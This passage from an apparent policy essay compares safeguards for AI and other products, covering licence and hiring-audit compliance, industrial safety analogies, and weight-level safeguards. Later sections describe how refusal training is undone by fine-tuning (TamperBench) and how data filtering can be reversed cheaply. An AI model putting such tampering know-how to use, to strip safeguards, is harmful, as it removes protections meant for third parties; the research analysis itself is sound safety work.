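A later audit tested a much easier duty, which is to include the licence text and keep the copyright notice when redistributing a work. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 require this but otherwise allow almost any use. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked 4,077 models labelled with these licences and found that 95.8% lacked the licence text. Where a model had both the text and a notice, the application built on it kept the notice in only 121 of 2,104 cases (5.75%).

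These licences don't restrict harmful use, so the findings don't show whether developers would obey rules against it. The audit also covers only models whose makers named their training data, a small minority on Hugging Face. But it suggests how much a developer can expect from a written duty. Copying a short text file is among the easiest duties to meet, and large companies also failed to do it. Among 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent organisations, seven met both requirements.

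The same audit found that 74.2% of the applications on GitHub had a licence text and a copyright notice of their own, against 3.2% of the models on Hugging Face. GitHub's pages are organised around files, and its users expect to see one named LICENSE. Hugging Face lets people record a licence as a label on the model's description page. Jewitt and colleagues think this difference in design helps explain the gap. The two sites also attract different people and host different things, so the comparison can't prove it. If they are right, Hugging Face could improve compliance across a million models by changing its upload form.

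Even a licence that stayed attached to every copy would be hard to enforce. These are copyright licences, and Klyman notes that it is unclear whether copyright protects a model's weights. If it doesn't, a developer may have no case against somebody who ignores the restrictions. The developer also usually wouldn't know about the violation. McDuff and colleagues, who favour these licences, describe the tools for tracking adherence as "severely lacking". Software that scans code can detect that a program uses a certain model, but it can't determine whether the program's owner is using it to tutor children or to harass them.

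### New York's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent audit of the tool each year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit covers bias by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law is an unusually useful test of administrative controls because employers that comply should have a summary on their websites, where anyone can look for it.

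For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each. With help from a follow-up survey, the researchers confirmed audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The other 95% may not have been breaking the law. Some employers may have had no hiring tool to audit, and the law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached in some other way. Two companies can therefore use the same program to rank applicants and have different duties, depending on how much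 weight their managers give the ranking. Each employer decides for itself whether its use is covered, and outsiders can't check that decision.

The study lists other possibilities. An employer may not know about the law, may be waiting for an auditor, or may have put the report on a page that is hard to find. It may have sent its notices by email, which the law allows. Or it may have paid for an audit and chosen not to publish the result. The researchers could therefore count the employers that had complied but not those that had failed to, an uncertainty they call "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

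Some employers have a reason to hide an audit. The law sets no limit on how biased a tool may be, but it requires employers to publish an "impact ratio", which is the rate at which a tool selects people from one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool picks 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has therefore complied with the city's law but given evidence to anyone who wants to sue it under federal law.

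The published results are consistent with employers responding to that incentive. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports the students found were below 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a related study that many, if not most, tools on the market fail that test, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The good results could also reflect better tools or faulty measurements, and nobody outside the companies can tell which explanation is right.

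A larger search, reported in *Auditing the Audits*, found little more. After hundreds of hours, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues had located 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so this gap is another case of null compliance.

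The contents of the reports were also weak. Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the audits leave them out of the ratios. Suppose that, in the example above, another 20 women applied without stating their sex and the tool rejected them all. The true ratio for women would be about 0.67, but the audit would still report 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues show that tools that appear to pass the four-fifths test could often fail it once the missing applicants are counted. Some audits also used test data instead of data from the employer's real applicants.

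### What the city's reviews were worth

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints and received very few. Rejected applicants rarely know whether a tool was used in the decision, which makes it hard for them to complain. Those who tried might not have got through. When auditors from the New York State Comptroller's office made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

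The Comptroller's report, published in December 2025, covered the law's first two years. In that time the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems. They blamed the department's methods. It had not used its own enforcement workbook, and it had not consulted the city's technology office despite having an arrangement to do so. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, add that the department never tested whether its complaint system was picking up cases under this law.

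These figures allow a rough estimate of what an employer had to fear, using the deterrence formula. The department did 16 reviews a year. Its reviewers found one problem where the Comptroller found 17, so take the chance of detection as 1 in 17. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day, which makes $45,000 for a breach that lasts 30 days. The number of employers the law covers is unknown. If it is 10,000, an employer in breach could expect to pay

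(16 / 10,000) × (1 / 17) × $45,000 ≈ $4 a year.

The number of employers is a guess, but large changes to it don't alter the conclusion. With only 1,000 covered employers, the expected penalty would be $42, still far less than the price of an independent audit. The table keeps the number of employers at 10,000 and changes the other assumptions.

| Change to the estimate | Expected penalty a year |
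|---|---|
| No change | $4 |
| The fine runs for a whole year ($547,500) | $52 |
| Reviewers find every breach they look at | $72 |
| The city does 1,000 reviews a year | $265 |
| The city reviews every employer every year | $2,647 |
| The city does 1,000 reviews and finds every breach | $4,500 |

A thousand competent reviews a year would deter more than ten thousand of the kind the department was doing. Even the $4 figure may be too high for an employer that published nothing, because DLA Piper describes the 32 reviews as checks of audits that companies had posted. If that is right, an employer could avoid review altogether by not posting an audit.

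Enforcement in New York may already be stricter. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including asking some employers to demonstrate their tools. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Employers still decide whether the law applies to them, however, so the department will probably find more faults in published audits than cases where an employer should have published one and didn't.

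### A technical measure that deployers may skip

Like written rules, technical safeguards can fail when each deployer has to act. One example is watermarking, which puts a signal in an AI-generated image that software can read to tell that the image is artificial. In *Missing the Mark*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 of the most widely used AI image generators before the EU's AI Act required such marking, and found adequate watermarking in only a minority.

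Many image services run on a model that someone else trained. If the developer makes watermarking optional, a service can ignore it as easily as an optional filter. The service also gains little by turning it on, because the people deceived by fake images are seldom its customers. A provider that hosts the model and marks every image before sending it out avoids this problem, at least for images made on its own service.

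### What written rules are good for

Usage policies can be useful even if they don't deter every deployer, because they give a provider grounds to act against the offenders it finds. Customers have accepted the terms, so the provider can limit or close an account without waiting for a court to decide that its owner has committed a crime. This matters most for conduct that is harmful but legal, or legal in the offender's country. The provider can't do this to someone who runs the model at home without an account.

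Policies also work on people who want to follow them. Klyman expects most companies to comply even with licences that developers can't easily enforce, because their lawyers dislike the risk, and notes that most users don't want to produce forbidden content. One employer that answered the survey for *Null Compliance* had stopped using its hiring tools for jobs in New York to comply with the law. It would appear in the results as an employer with no audit, so the study's counts miss at least this effect of the law. It is unclear whether this helped applicants, since the law doesn't require bias audits of human recruiters.

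Developers also use their own usage policies as specifications for engineering controls. OpenAI filtered GPT-4's training data to remove some of the content that its policies forbade, and Anthropic has used its policy to define which requests count as unsafe when testing whether Claude refuses too much. A policy used this way can affect deployers who have never read it. Developers are less likely to turn a ban into an engineering control if it appears in only a few policies, because they have less reason to collect the examples they would need to train a model or build a filter.

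After harm has occurred, a written rule can help a court decide who was careless. Connecticut's law on automated employment tools, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York's but requires notices instead of audits. According to Cunningham and Witt, courts there that are judging a discrimination claim may consider whether the employer tested its tool for bias. That gives employers a reason to test and to keep the results even if no inspector visits, which New York's law does not reliably do.

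Developers protect themselves in the same way. Meta's Llama licences require users to cover the company's losses from third-party claims over their use of the model. A large bank can afford to cover those losses and will take care to avoid such claims. A freelancer with $50,000 can't cover a large loss, so if the victim's claim against Meta also fails, the victim bears most of it.

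## What happened when other industries built safeguards into the product?

Other industries have also had to protect people from products in places that inspectors rarely see. Australia banned a material for kitchen benchtops because small workshops kept breaking the rules about its dust. American hospitals bought needles with built-in protection. Workers in German factories often disable the guards on their machines. The drone manufacturer DJI replaced a built-in barrier with warnings.

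### Australia's ban on engineered stone

Engineered stone is a manufactured slab of minerals, usually bound with resin, that can contain up to 90% crystalline silica. Cutting it releases fine dust that can cause silicosis, an incurable and sometimes fatal lung disease. Doctors reported the first Australian case linked to the material in 2015, and Australia banned its use in 2024. Safe Work Australia, the national policy agency for workplace safety, recommended the ban in its *Decision Regulation Impact Statement* (2023), which explains why earlier measures had failed.

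Governments first tried to control silica dust with workplace rules. Since 2011, model national laws had required businesses to eliminate the risk from the dust or reduce it as far as was reasonably practicable. As silicosis cases mounted, governments prohibited uncontrolled dry cutting and halved the permitted exposure. Screening programmes that began in 2018 found probable or confirmed silicosis in about 11% of 4,743 workers. The disease often takes years to appear, so much of that damage may predate the stricter rules. Inspectors' records are therefore better evidence of whether workshops obeyed the rules. In 2021, an inspector in Victoria saw a worker polishing a slab with a power tool while wetting the slab from a bottle with a small hole in the lid. Another firm ignored two official notices about dry grinding and other failings, and a court fined it A$10,000.

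Safe Work Australia partly blamed the structure of the industry. Between 750 and 1,250 businesses cut and installed the stone, and 86% of them were sole traders or had 20 or fewer employees. Many knew little about the hazard or their legal duties. Some suppliers made this worse by classifying the stone as not hazardous in their safety sheets, while also noting there that working on it could release silica.

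The threat of punishment was weak. The agency lists 12 successful prosecutions since 2021, with fines totaling A$894,500. Half were A$10,000 or less. Spread over 1,000 workshops and two and a half years, the total comes to about A$360 per workshop per year. Inspectors could also order a business to stop work, so the real threat was greater, but careful dust control could easily cost a workshop more.

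As a form of substitution, the agency considered banning only stone with 40% silica or more, with or without a licensing scheme for the rest. It found no evidence that stone below 40% was safe. Victoria already used that figure in its rules, but had chosen it to cover most products then on sale. Inspectors also couldn't measure the silica in a slab directly, so they would have had to rely on the manufacturer's paperwork. The same workshops would still have cut the stone, perhaps with less care if they thought the new stone was safer.

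Workshops can still break a ban on use, but it is easier to enforce than the dust rules because an inspector only has to find newly installed stone, not catch someone cutting it unsafely. Imports were also a control point, since about 12 importers brought in almost all the stone. But *IAE Additional Analysis Prohibition on the Use of Engineered Stone* (2024), a later government paper, lists continued imports into Australia, whether knowing or not, as a possible problem.

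Most of the estimated cost of a full ban came from stone already in people's homes. Safe Work Australia put the total at A$251.1 million over the ban's introduction and first ten years. All but A$10.6 million of this was for licensing electricians, plumbers and other trades to work on existing benchtops, which nearly 180,000 businesses might do.

Opponents reasonably argued that the government should first have waited to see whether the recent dust rules worked, but silicosis can take 10 to 30 years to develop, so waiting for proof would have exposed more workers. The same delay means that nobody can yet say how many cases the ban has prevented, so the argument for elimination here rests on the failure of the alternatives.

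### Safer needles in American hospitals

The evidence on needles is much better. American hospital staff sometimes prick themselves with used needles, which can transmit HIV and hepatitis. A federal standard had required safer working practices since 1991. The Needlestick Safety and Prevention Act, signed in November 2000, added a requirement that employers provide devices with built-in protection, such as a shield that covers the point after use. Employers also had to involve frontline staff in choosing the devices and keep a detailed log of injuries.

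*Percutaneous Injuries before and after the Needlestick Safety and Prevention Act* (Phillips, Conaway and Jagger, 2012) examined 23,908 injuries at 85 hospitals in ten states between 1995 and 2005. Injuries per 100 full-time staff had tended to rise before the Act. They fell by about 38% in 2001 (95% confidence interval 35% to 41%) and stayed well below their earlier level through 2005.

The study had no comparison group, and the hospitals had volunteered their data. The Act also changed several things at once, since federal inspectors issued more citations while hospitals were switching to the new devices. Still, the large drop came only in the year after the Act, even though some hospitals had bought safer needles before 2001 and the 1991 standard had been in force for a decade. Phillips and colleagues reasonably conclude that the Act contributed to the drop. They couldn't check whether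 infections also fell, because no national data existed.

Operating theatres provide a rough comparison. Jagger, Berguer and colleagues, in *Increase in Sharps Injuries in Surgical Settings Versus Nonsurgical Settings*, analysed 87 hospitals from 1993 to 2006 and found that sharps injuries in surgery rose after the Act. Surgical teams had paid little attention to the requirement for safer devices. Relias Media's *5 years after needlestick law* reported that almost no operating theatres used blunt suture needles five years after the Act, and also found resistance in anaesthesia and allergy clinics. Because the law applied to surgeons too, the difference suggests that it reduced injuries mainly where the needles themselves changed.

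The needles also improved. Early designs often relied on a shield that the nurse had to activate. By the Act's tenth anniversary, manufacturers had developed passive devices that need no extra step, as Relias Media's *Needlesticks, sharps injuries dropping but safety device push must continue* describes. These devices remove the risk that a tired nurse will forget to close the shield.

This success is only partly relevant to the many small deployers of AI. Nurses are too numerous to watch, but they use what their hospital buys, and hospitals are easy to find and inspect. The Act could therefore work through hospital purchasing departments, whereas freelancers who download a model choose it themselves.

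### Machine guards that workers bypass

A typical guard on a metalworking machine is a door with a switch that stops the machine when the door opens. In one common design, a metal tongue on the door fits into the switch when the door is shut. An operator can unscrew the tongue and leave it in the switch, and the machine will then run with the door open.

European rules already required guards that people could not bypass easily, and a technical standard defined "easily" as by hand or with a readily available object, such as a coin or a screw. In *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, a study for Germany's accident insurers, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) asked 940 people, mostly inspectors and safety specialists, to estimate what share of guards were out of action, permanently or some of the time. The average estimate was about 37%. Companies' own safety specialists put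 it at just under a third.

The researchers also had inspectors document 202 cases of bypassed guards in factories. Bypassing a guard took 12 minutes on average, and about three quarters of cases needed no special effort such as buying or making a tool. Most of the machines (58%) dated from 1995 or later, so old equipment wasn't the main cause. In 19 cases the manufacturer's own service staff had shown the customer how to bypass the guard, and in ten the machine had come with a means of doing so, such as a code or a key.

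Operators most often bypassed guards to work faster. Many also did it because the guard blocked their view of the tool while it was cutting. In about 30% to 40% of the cases involving automatic running or setting up, the machine offered no safe way to do the job with the guard in place. *Playing Dangerously with Fire* (Hofmann, 2022), an article written with the accident insurers, attributes most bypassing to design shortcomings of this kind.

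When operators bypassed a guard for a particular task, they left it bypassed during normal automatic running in more than two thirds of cases. They also considered bypassing less dangerous than the inspectors did, rating the risk at 2.5 on average on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with the inspectors' 4.2. Apfeld and colleagues suggest that people who bypass a guard every day without an accident come to regard doing so as harmless. Employers tolerated the practice in nearly 60% of cases.

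A later survey by DGUV, the umbrella body for the same insurers, found that the problem persisted. In *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, 839 people surveyed between 2020 and 2022 estimated that 27.2% of machines had bypassed guards, 10% permanently. In wood and metal companies the figure was 39.6%. The two studies can't establish a trend because the earlier one counted guards and the later one counted machines, although 57.3% of respondents to the later survey thought bypassing had become less common over the previous decade. Both studies rely on estimates by people who know the factories but may misjudge what happens when they aren't there.

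An estimated 37.1% of machines were affected in firms with fewer than 50 employees, compared with 23.1% in large firms. The type of guard also mattered. About 45% of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently bypassed movable guards such as doors, but only 15% said so of devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when someone reaches in. DGUV explains that people generally find these devices less of a hindrance.

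These figures show that workers will remove even a safeguard that protects their own hands if it makes the job harder. Guards are still useful, though. If workers bypass them on a quarter of machines, the other three quarters are still guarded, and training alone has a poor record of preventing injuries.

### Why DJI removed its no-fly zones

DJI introduced geofencing in 2013, when there were few formal rules for consumer drones. The drone's software used satellite positioning to compare its location with a map and stopped it from flying in restricted zones, such as those around airports and prisons. A pilot who had permission to fly in a restricted zone had to ask DJI to unlock it.

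DJI began replacing these barriers with warnings in Britain and parts of Europe in January 2024, in the United States a year later, and in all its remaining markets in November 2025 (DJI, 2025). A pilot who approaches an airport now sees an alert and can keep flying.

DJI gave several reasons. Aviation regulators hold the pilot responsible, and in more than ten years they had not made geofencing compulsory, preferring measures such as Remote ID, a radio signal that identifies a drone. DJI's map didn't always match the official Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) map. American pilots who got instant official approval for a flight could still have to wait for DJI's staff to review a separate request, which was a serious problem for emergency services.

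The complaint about delays is the strongest of these. A drone can detect its location but not whether its pilot has permission to fly there, so a barrier based on location alone will sometimes stop the police. But DJI could correct its map without removing the barrier. The pilots' association AOPA notes that the American announcement came ten days after the government took a step towards a possible ban on DJI's drones, which made some people sceptical. DJI denied any political motive.

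Earlier research gave reason to doubt that warnings would be enough. AVweb's *ERAU Study Finds Drone Collision Risks Near Airports* reports a 2018 study by Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, which compared recorded drone flights with DJI's zones. Zones that restricted flight deterred pilots, but those that only displayed a warning, or that pilots could easily override, had no significant effect.

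Nobody has shown how the change affected safety. The FAA received 601 reports of drones near airports from April to June 2026, nearly twice as many as in the previous three months (Magill, 2026, *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter*). But sightings usually rise in warmer weather, and there were 617 in the same months of 2025. Both years came after the American change, so comparing them can't show its effect. The totals also include other makers' drones.

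The remaining measures also have weaknesses. ASSURE, a group of universities that did a study for the FAA, reported in July 2025 that the removal of DJI's geofencing raised safety and security concerns. According to Flying, the study also found that Remote ID had a short range and that few pilots had adopted it. The FAA rarely punishes pilots who break the rules. It announced fines for 18 drone operations that broke the rules between 2023 and 2025, and action against the licences of eight pilots in 2025. Some experts want the FAA to require all manufacturers to include geofencing, according to The Watch's *Drones pose increasing risk to airliners near major U.S. airports*.

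Even compulsory geofencing would cover only the areas marked on its map. In January 2025, five days before the American change, a DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft in California. AOPA points out that the aircraft seems to have been outside the area that authorities had temporarily closed to drones, so geofencing that area might not have prevented the collision.

### Which of the conditions for success AI meets

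In these four cases, built-in safeguards worked best when a few organisations controlled supply, the product stayed useful, the hazard was recognisable whatever the user's purpose, and users couldn't easily remove the protection. Four cases are too few to prove a general rule.

| Case | Who controlled supply | Loss of usefulness | Can the hazard be recognised without knowing the purpose? | Ease of removal |
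|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered stone | About 12 importers | Small, since other benchtops exist | Yes | Nothing to remove |
| Safety needles | Hospital buyers | Small on most wards, more disputed in surgery | Yes | Little reason to try |
| Machine guards | Machine makers and the firms that buy from them | Often large | Yes | About 12 minutes |
| Drone no-fly zones | One dominant manufacturer | Large for pilots with permission | Only partly | Easy for DJI, through an update |

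The drone case adds another condition, that somebody must have a duty to keep the safeguard. DJI paid to handle unlocking requests and its customers put up with delays, while much of the benefit went to people in other aircraft. No regulator required the barrier, so DJI was free to drop it. An AI provider that filters requests voluntarily is in a similar position. It pays for the filter and loses some customers to less strict competitors, while most of the people the filter protects are not its customers.

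Open-weight models meet the condition on supply only until their release. Before then, a few developers control the supply, much as importers did with stone in Australia. After release, anyone can copy the weights for almost nothing, whereas every stone slab has to come from a factory and pass through a port. Anyone who alters a model and uploads the result becomes another supplier. Weights also don't wear out, so old copies can stay in use, like the benchtops already in people's kitchens. Safer needles could replace older ones quickly because hospitals throw needles away after one use.

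A safeguard reduces a model's usefulness more for some deployers than for others. A translation agency loses nothing if a developer leaves dangerous virology out of a model, but a vaccine laboratory may need it. A filter that blocks requests for malicious code will sometimes block a security team that needs such code to test its own defences. Like the operator who can't see the cutting tool, that team may look for a way to disable the filter and then leave it off.

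Many harmful uses of AI can't be recognised without knowing the user's purpose. Used needles and silica dust, by contrast, are dangerous whatever the intentions of the people handling them. Some requests to a model are nearly as clearly dangerous, such as one for detailed instructions for making a nerve agent. But a polite email asking a customer to confirm an account number may be ordinary business or the start of a fraud, and the text can be identical. A built-in safeguard that checks only the text can't then block the fraud without also blocking legitimate business.

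The last condition, that users can't easily remove the protection, is much harder to meet for a safeguard inside downloaded weights than for a filter on the provider's server. The German operators had to spend their 12 minutes again on every machine, but once one person has removed a safeguard from an open-weight model and shared the result, everyone else only has to download it.

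## Which safeguards can be built into a model's weights?

When someone downloads a model, only the safeguards in its weights are certain to come with it, since a deployer can leave out a separate filter. Developers have three main ways to build safeguards into the weights. They can train the model to refuse harmful requests, try to remove hazardous knowledge after the model has learned it, or keep hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

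### How the three methods work

In the first stage, called pretraining, a developer trains a model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Each prediction leads to tiny changes in the weights. After hundreds of billions of tokens, the model has learned grammar, facts and skills, including some the developer doesn't want it to have. The developer then trains it further on much less data to make it a useful assistant.

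Refusal training belongs to this later stage. The developer collects requests the model should decline and requests it should answer, then adjusts the weights until the model responds to each as intended. Refusal training mainly changes when the model answers, not what it knows. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, did this on a small scale, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models on medical questions paired with one-sentence refusals and on ordinary requests paired with normal answers.

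Unlearning targets a model's hazardous knowledge. The developer prepares a "forget" set of texts on the hazardous subject and a "retain" set of harmless ones. As a model reads, its layers produce patterns of numbers, called activations, that represent the text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested circuit breaking, which trains the model to keep its activations for the retain texts unchanged while making those for the forget texts point in an unrelated direction, at right angles to the original. If this works, the model can no longer make sense of hazardous text. Rathi and Radford tested a similar method that pushes the activations for forget texts towards a random pattern.

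Data filtering happens before pretraining. Software searches the training data for hazardous material and deletes it, and the developer trains the model from scratch on the rest.

Refusal training and unlearning both start with a model that already has the knowledge, and most of it seems to survive. Jain and colleagues, cited by O'Brien and colleagues, found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities. The ability seems to be gone, but a little more fine-tuning revives it. Someone would have to teach the subject to a model that never learned it, which takes suitable training material as well as computing power.

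### How easily refusals come undone

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how well refusals survive tampering, meaning changes to a model's weights or internal activations. It tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, including five that other researchers had hardened. An automated judge scored each model's responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for specific and convincing help.

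A model that complies with every request isn't much of a threat if it has lost most of its knowledge, so the researchers counted only cases where the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Even so, at least one kind of tampering pushed every model's harmfulness score above 0.74. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but two larger ones, with 32 billion and 70 billion, were about as easy to alter in a smaller trial.

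Hardening helped little and could make a model much less capable. The best of the five hardened models had a worst-case score 0.12 lower than the ordinary version's. Even before any tampering, it scored about 18% on the general test, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version, so few deployers would choose it.

Outside tests also tend to find hardening weaker than its inventors claim. Researchers usually measure retraining in steps, each of which is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, inventors often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but outside testers have found that the best defences withstand several hundred.

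Deployers can also remove refusals by accident. In TamperBench, retraining on harmless data, such as a company might use to adapt a model to its business, made models more willing to answer harmful requests. A company that did this might not notice the change, because it would have no reason to make harmful requests itself. Among many small deployers, accidental removal may be more common than sabotage.

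Hardening looks more promising against such accidents. In a weaker attack, only a small share of the retraining data was harmful. A defence tuned against this attack reduced one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, but another's only from 0.56 to 0.41. A weak attack differs from an accident, but a safeguard that a determined person can remove may still protect deployers who don't intend to remove it.

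The results are much more discouraging for deliberate disasters. In the earlier example with 175,000 deployers, a built-in control was better than a usage policy unless the chance of somebody breaking it for everyone exceeded about 63%. For refusals in open-weight models, that chance now looks close to 100%. But TamperBench covered only refusal-based safeguards, so its results don't apply to models that never learned the hazardous material.

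### What filtering achieved in Deep Ignorance

The most thorough test of data filtering for open-weight models is *Deep Ignorance*, by researchers from the non-profit AI laboratory EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and Oxford University. They filtered biology related to bioweapons out of the training data, but measured the effect with questions that experts had designed to be harmless in themselves.

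Training collections contain hundreds of millions of documents, so the filter had to use little computing. The researchers used an AI model to draw up a list of keywords from 24,453 documents on the subject, and software then flagged every document containing at least two of them. More than 91% of the collection passed without being flagged. A small classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, then identified which of the flagged documents were hazardous. The process used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

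The "strong" version of the filter skipped the classifier and deleted every document the keyword list flagged, or 8.42% of pretraining documents. The "weak" version used the classifier only for a last stage of training on selected, higher-quality text. The classifier cleared nearly half of the documents flagged in that stage, which suggests that a keyword list alone deletes a lot of harmless science.

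O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with the filter and some without. The standard multiple-choice test did not reliably measure what the models knew, because always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and wrote a second version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second version. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not measurably suffer.

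Before any tampering, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering. Filtering held up better when the researchers retrained the models on the missing subject. It withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much retraining as earlier safeguards had. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge. Filtering should therefore survive the accidental tampering that removes refusals.

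Retraining a model for ten thousand steps is cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the computing cost of one such run at about $50, and conclude that somebody who already had suitable data could reverse the filter for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues also say that this is not very much retraining, because anybody equipped to do a hundred steps can do several thousand more.

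They expect the data to be the bigger obstacle. The harmless research documents and test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and hazardous material would probably be harder to assemble. This is the best argument for filtering specialised knowledge, since people who can compile a good course on bioweapons have less need for a model to teach them. But only one person has to compile the material and share the retrained model for others to be able to use it.

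Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that the user supplies. The filtered models did well on 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers when each question came with the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking largely prevented this, so the two methods together covered more kinds of attack than either did alone. No combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

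This gap matters more as deployers connect models to search tools. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find a paper with a model's search tool could also find it without the model. Their argument suggests that the tool doesn't reveal secret information, but a model may still help by explaining a public paper to somebody who couldn't follow it.

The researchers also added documents with false information about the hazardous subject to the training data, hoping to make the model harder to retrain. They found no convincing benefit over filtering, and the false documents often improved the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that the biology-like text helped the models guess correctly.

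### Smaller pieces and larger models

The largest open-weight models have hundreds of times as many parameters as those in *Deep Ignorance*. Rathi and Radford looked for a trend across model sizes by training models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters with and without medical text. They also asked whether a filter should delete whole documents or only the hazardous tokens.

GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from scattered phrases in English documents. A filter that classifies whole documents may miss such fragments, or may discard a long article on farming because of one sentence about disease. Rathi and Radford's software instead estimated whether each token belonged to medicine. In one version, the model processed the medical tokens but didn't learn to predict them. In the other, a blank placeholder replaced them.

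Token filtering removed as much medical ability as document filtering but did less damage to the models' ability in biology, a neighbouring subject. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. With medical tokens replaced, the largest model was only as good at medicine as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering.

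These numbers measure how much a model fails to learn, and they overstate how hard it is to teach the subject later. In tests on the 1.8-billion-parameter models, reversing token removal took about 13 times as much retraining as reversing unlearning, but reversing document removal took only 1.5 times as much. *Deep Ignorance* also removed documents and found an advantage over unlearning of more than ten times. The two studies used different unlearning methods and recovery tests, and medicine is a much broader subject than bioweapons. Both studies found that filtering withstands retraining better than unlearning, but the size of the advantage isn't settled.

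Better filtering also depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by deleting anything remotely suspicious, but this makes the model somewhat worse at everything. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend might reverse in very large models, which may be able to learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

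### The cheap repair of protein models

Like models trained on text, protein language models can help with dangerous biology. They learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and scientists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Their developers typically release the weights, and several have left viral data out of training as a precaution.

In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues reported a test of this precaution. They trained copies of a widely used model family, ESM-2, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in their training data. The unfiltered models became much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins as they grew. The filtered models improved only 36% as much on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

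The researchers then retrained the filtered models on the missing proteins. This restored almost all of the lost performance and, for the largest model, cost at most about $80 in computing. Viral protein sequences are mostly public, so the difficulty of finding good data, which O'Brien and colleagues rely on, is hardly an obstacle here. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the data.

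Repair cost roughly $15 for a 650-million-parameter model and $47 to $79 for the 3-billion-parameter one. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, repairing a model a thousand times larger than the second would cost $50,000 to $80,000, which would stop most hobbyists but not a criminal group or a government. That is only a guess, since it extends a short trend in protein models to a very different kind of model.

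Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining as a share of their original training, whereas Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more. These results may conflict less than they seem to, because Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more text, while Maiwald and colleagues trained every size on the same amount of data. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the total amount of retraining could therefore have grown with model size even as its share of the original training shrank.

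### What a filter can and cannot remove

Filtering training data works best on precise knowledge that appears in few documents. A model can't work out the details of a particular virus from unrelated text, so removing the relevant papers leaves a gap in what it knows. Filtering works less well on tone. Two research groups that removed toxic text found that their models sometimes became easier to trick into bad behaviour, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to be rude or obliging from almost any text, because neither requires special facts, and that examples of toxic text may help it learn what to avoid.

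The same reasoning rules out filtering as a safeguard against most everyday misuse. A convincing fraudulent email needs only good grammar and a polite manner, and a model without those would be useless to honest deployers too. Hacking is an intermediate case because it requires specialised knowledge of particular flaws but also general programming skill, which is one of the main reasons people use these models.

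### Kimi K3.1 Pro, a test at full scale

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to filter hacking skill out of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is in the 3-trillion-parameter class and is one of the most capable open-weight models. Moonshot had noticed that each round of further training made the model better at breaking into software, although nobody had set out to teach it that. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security exercises in reinforcement learning (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

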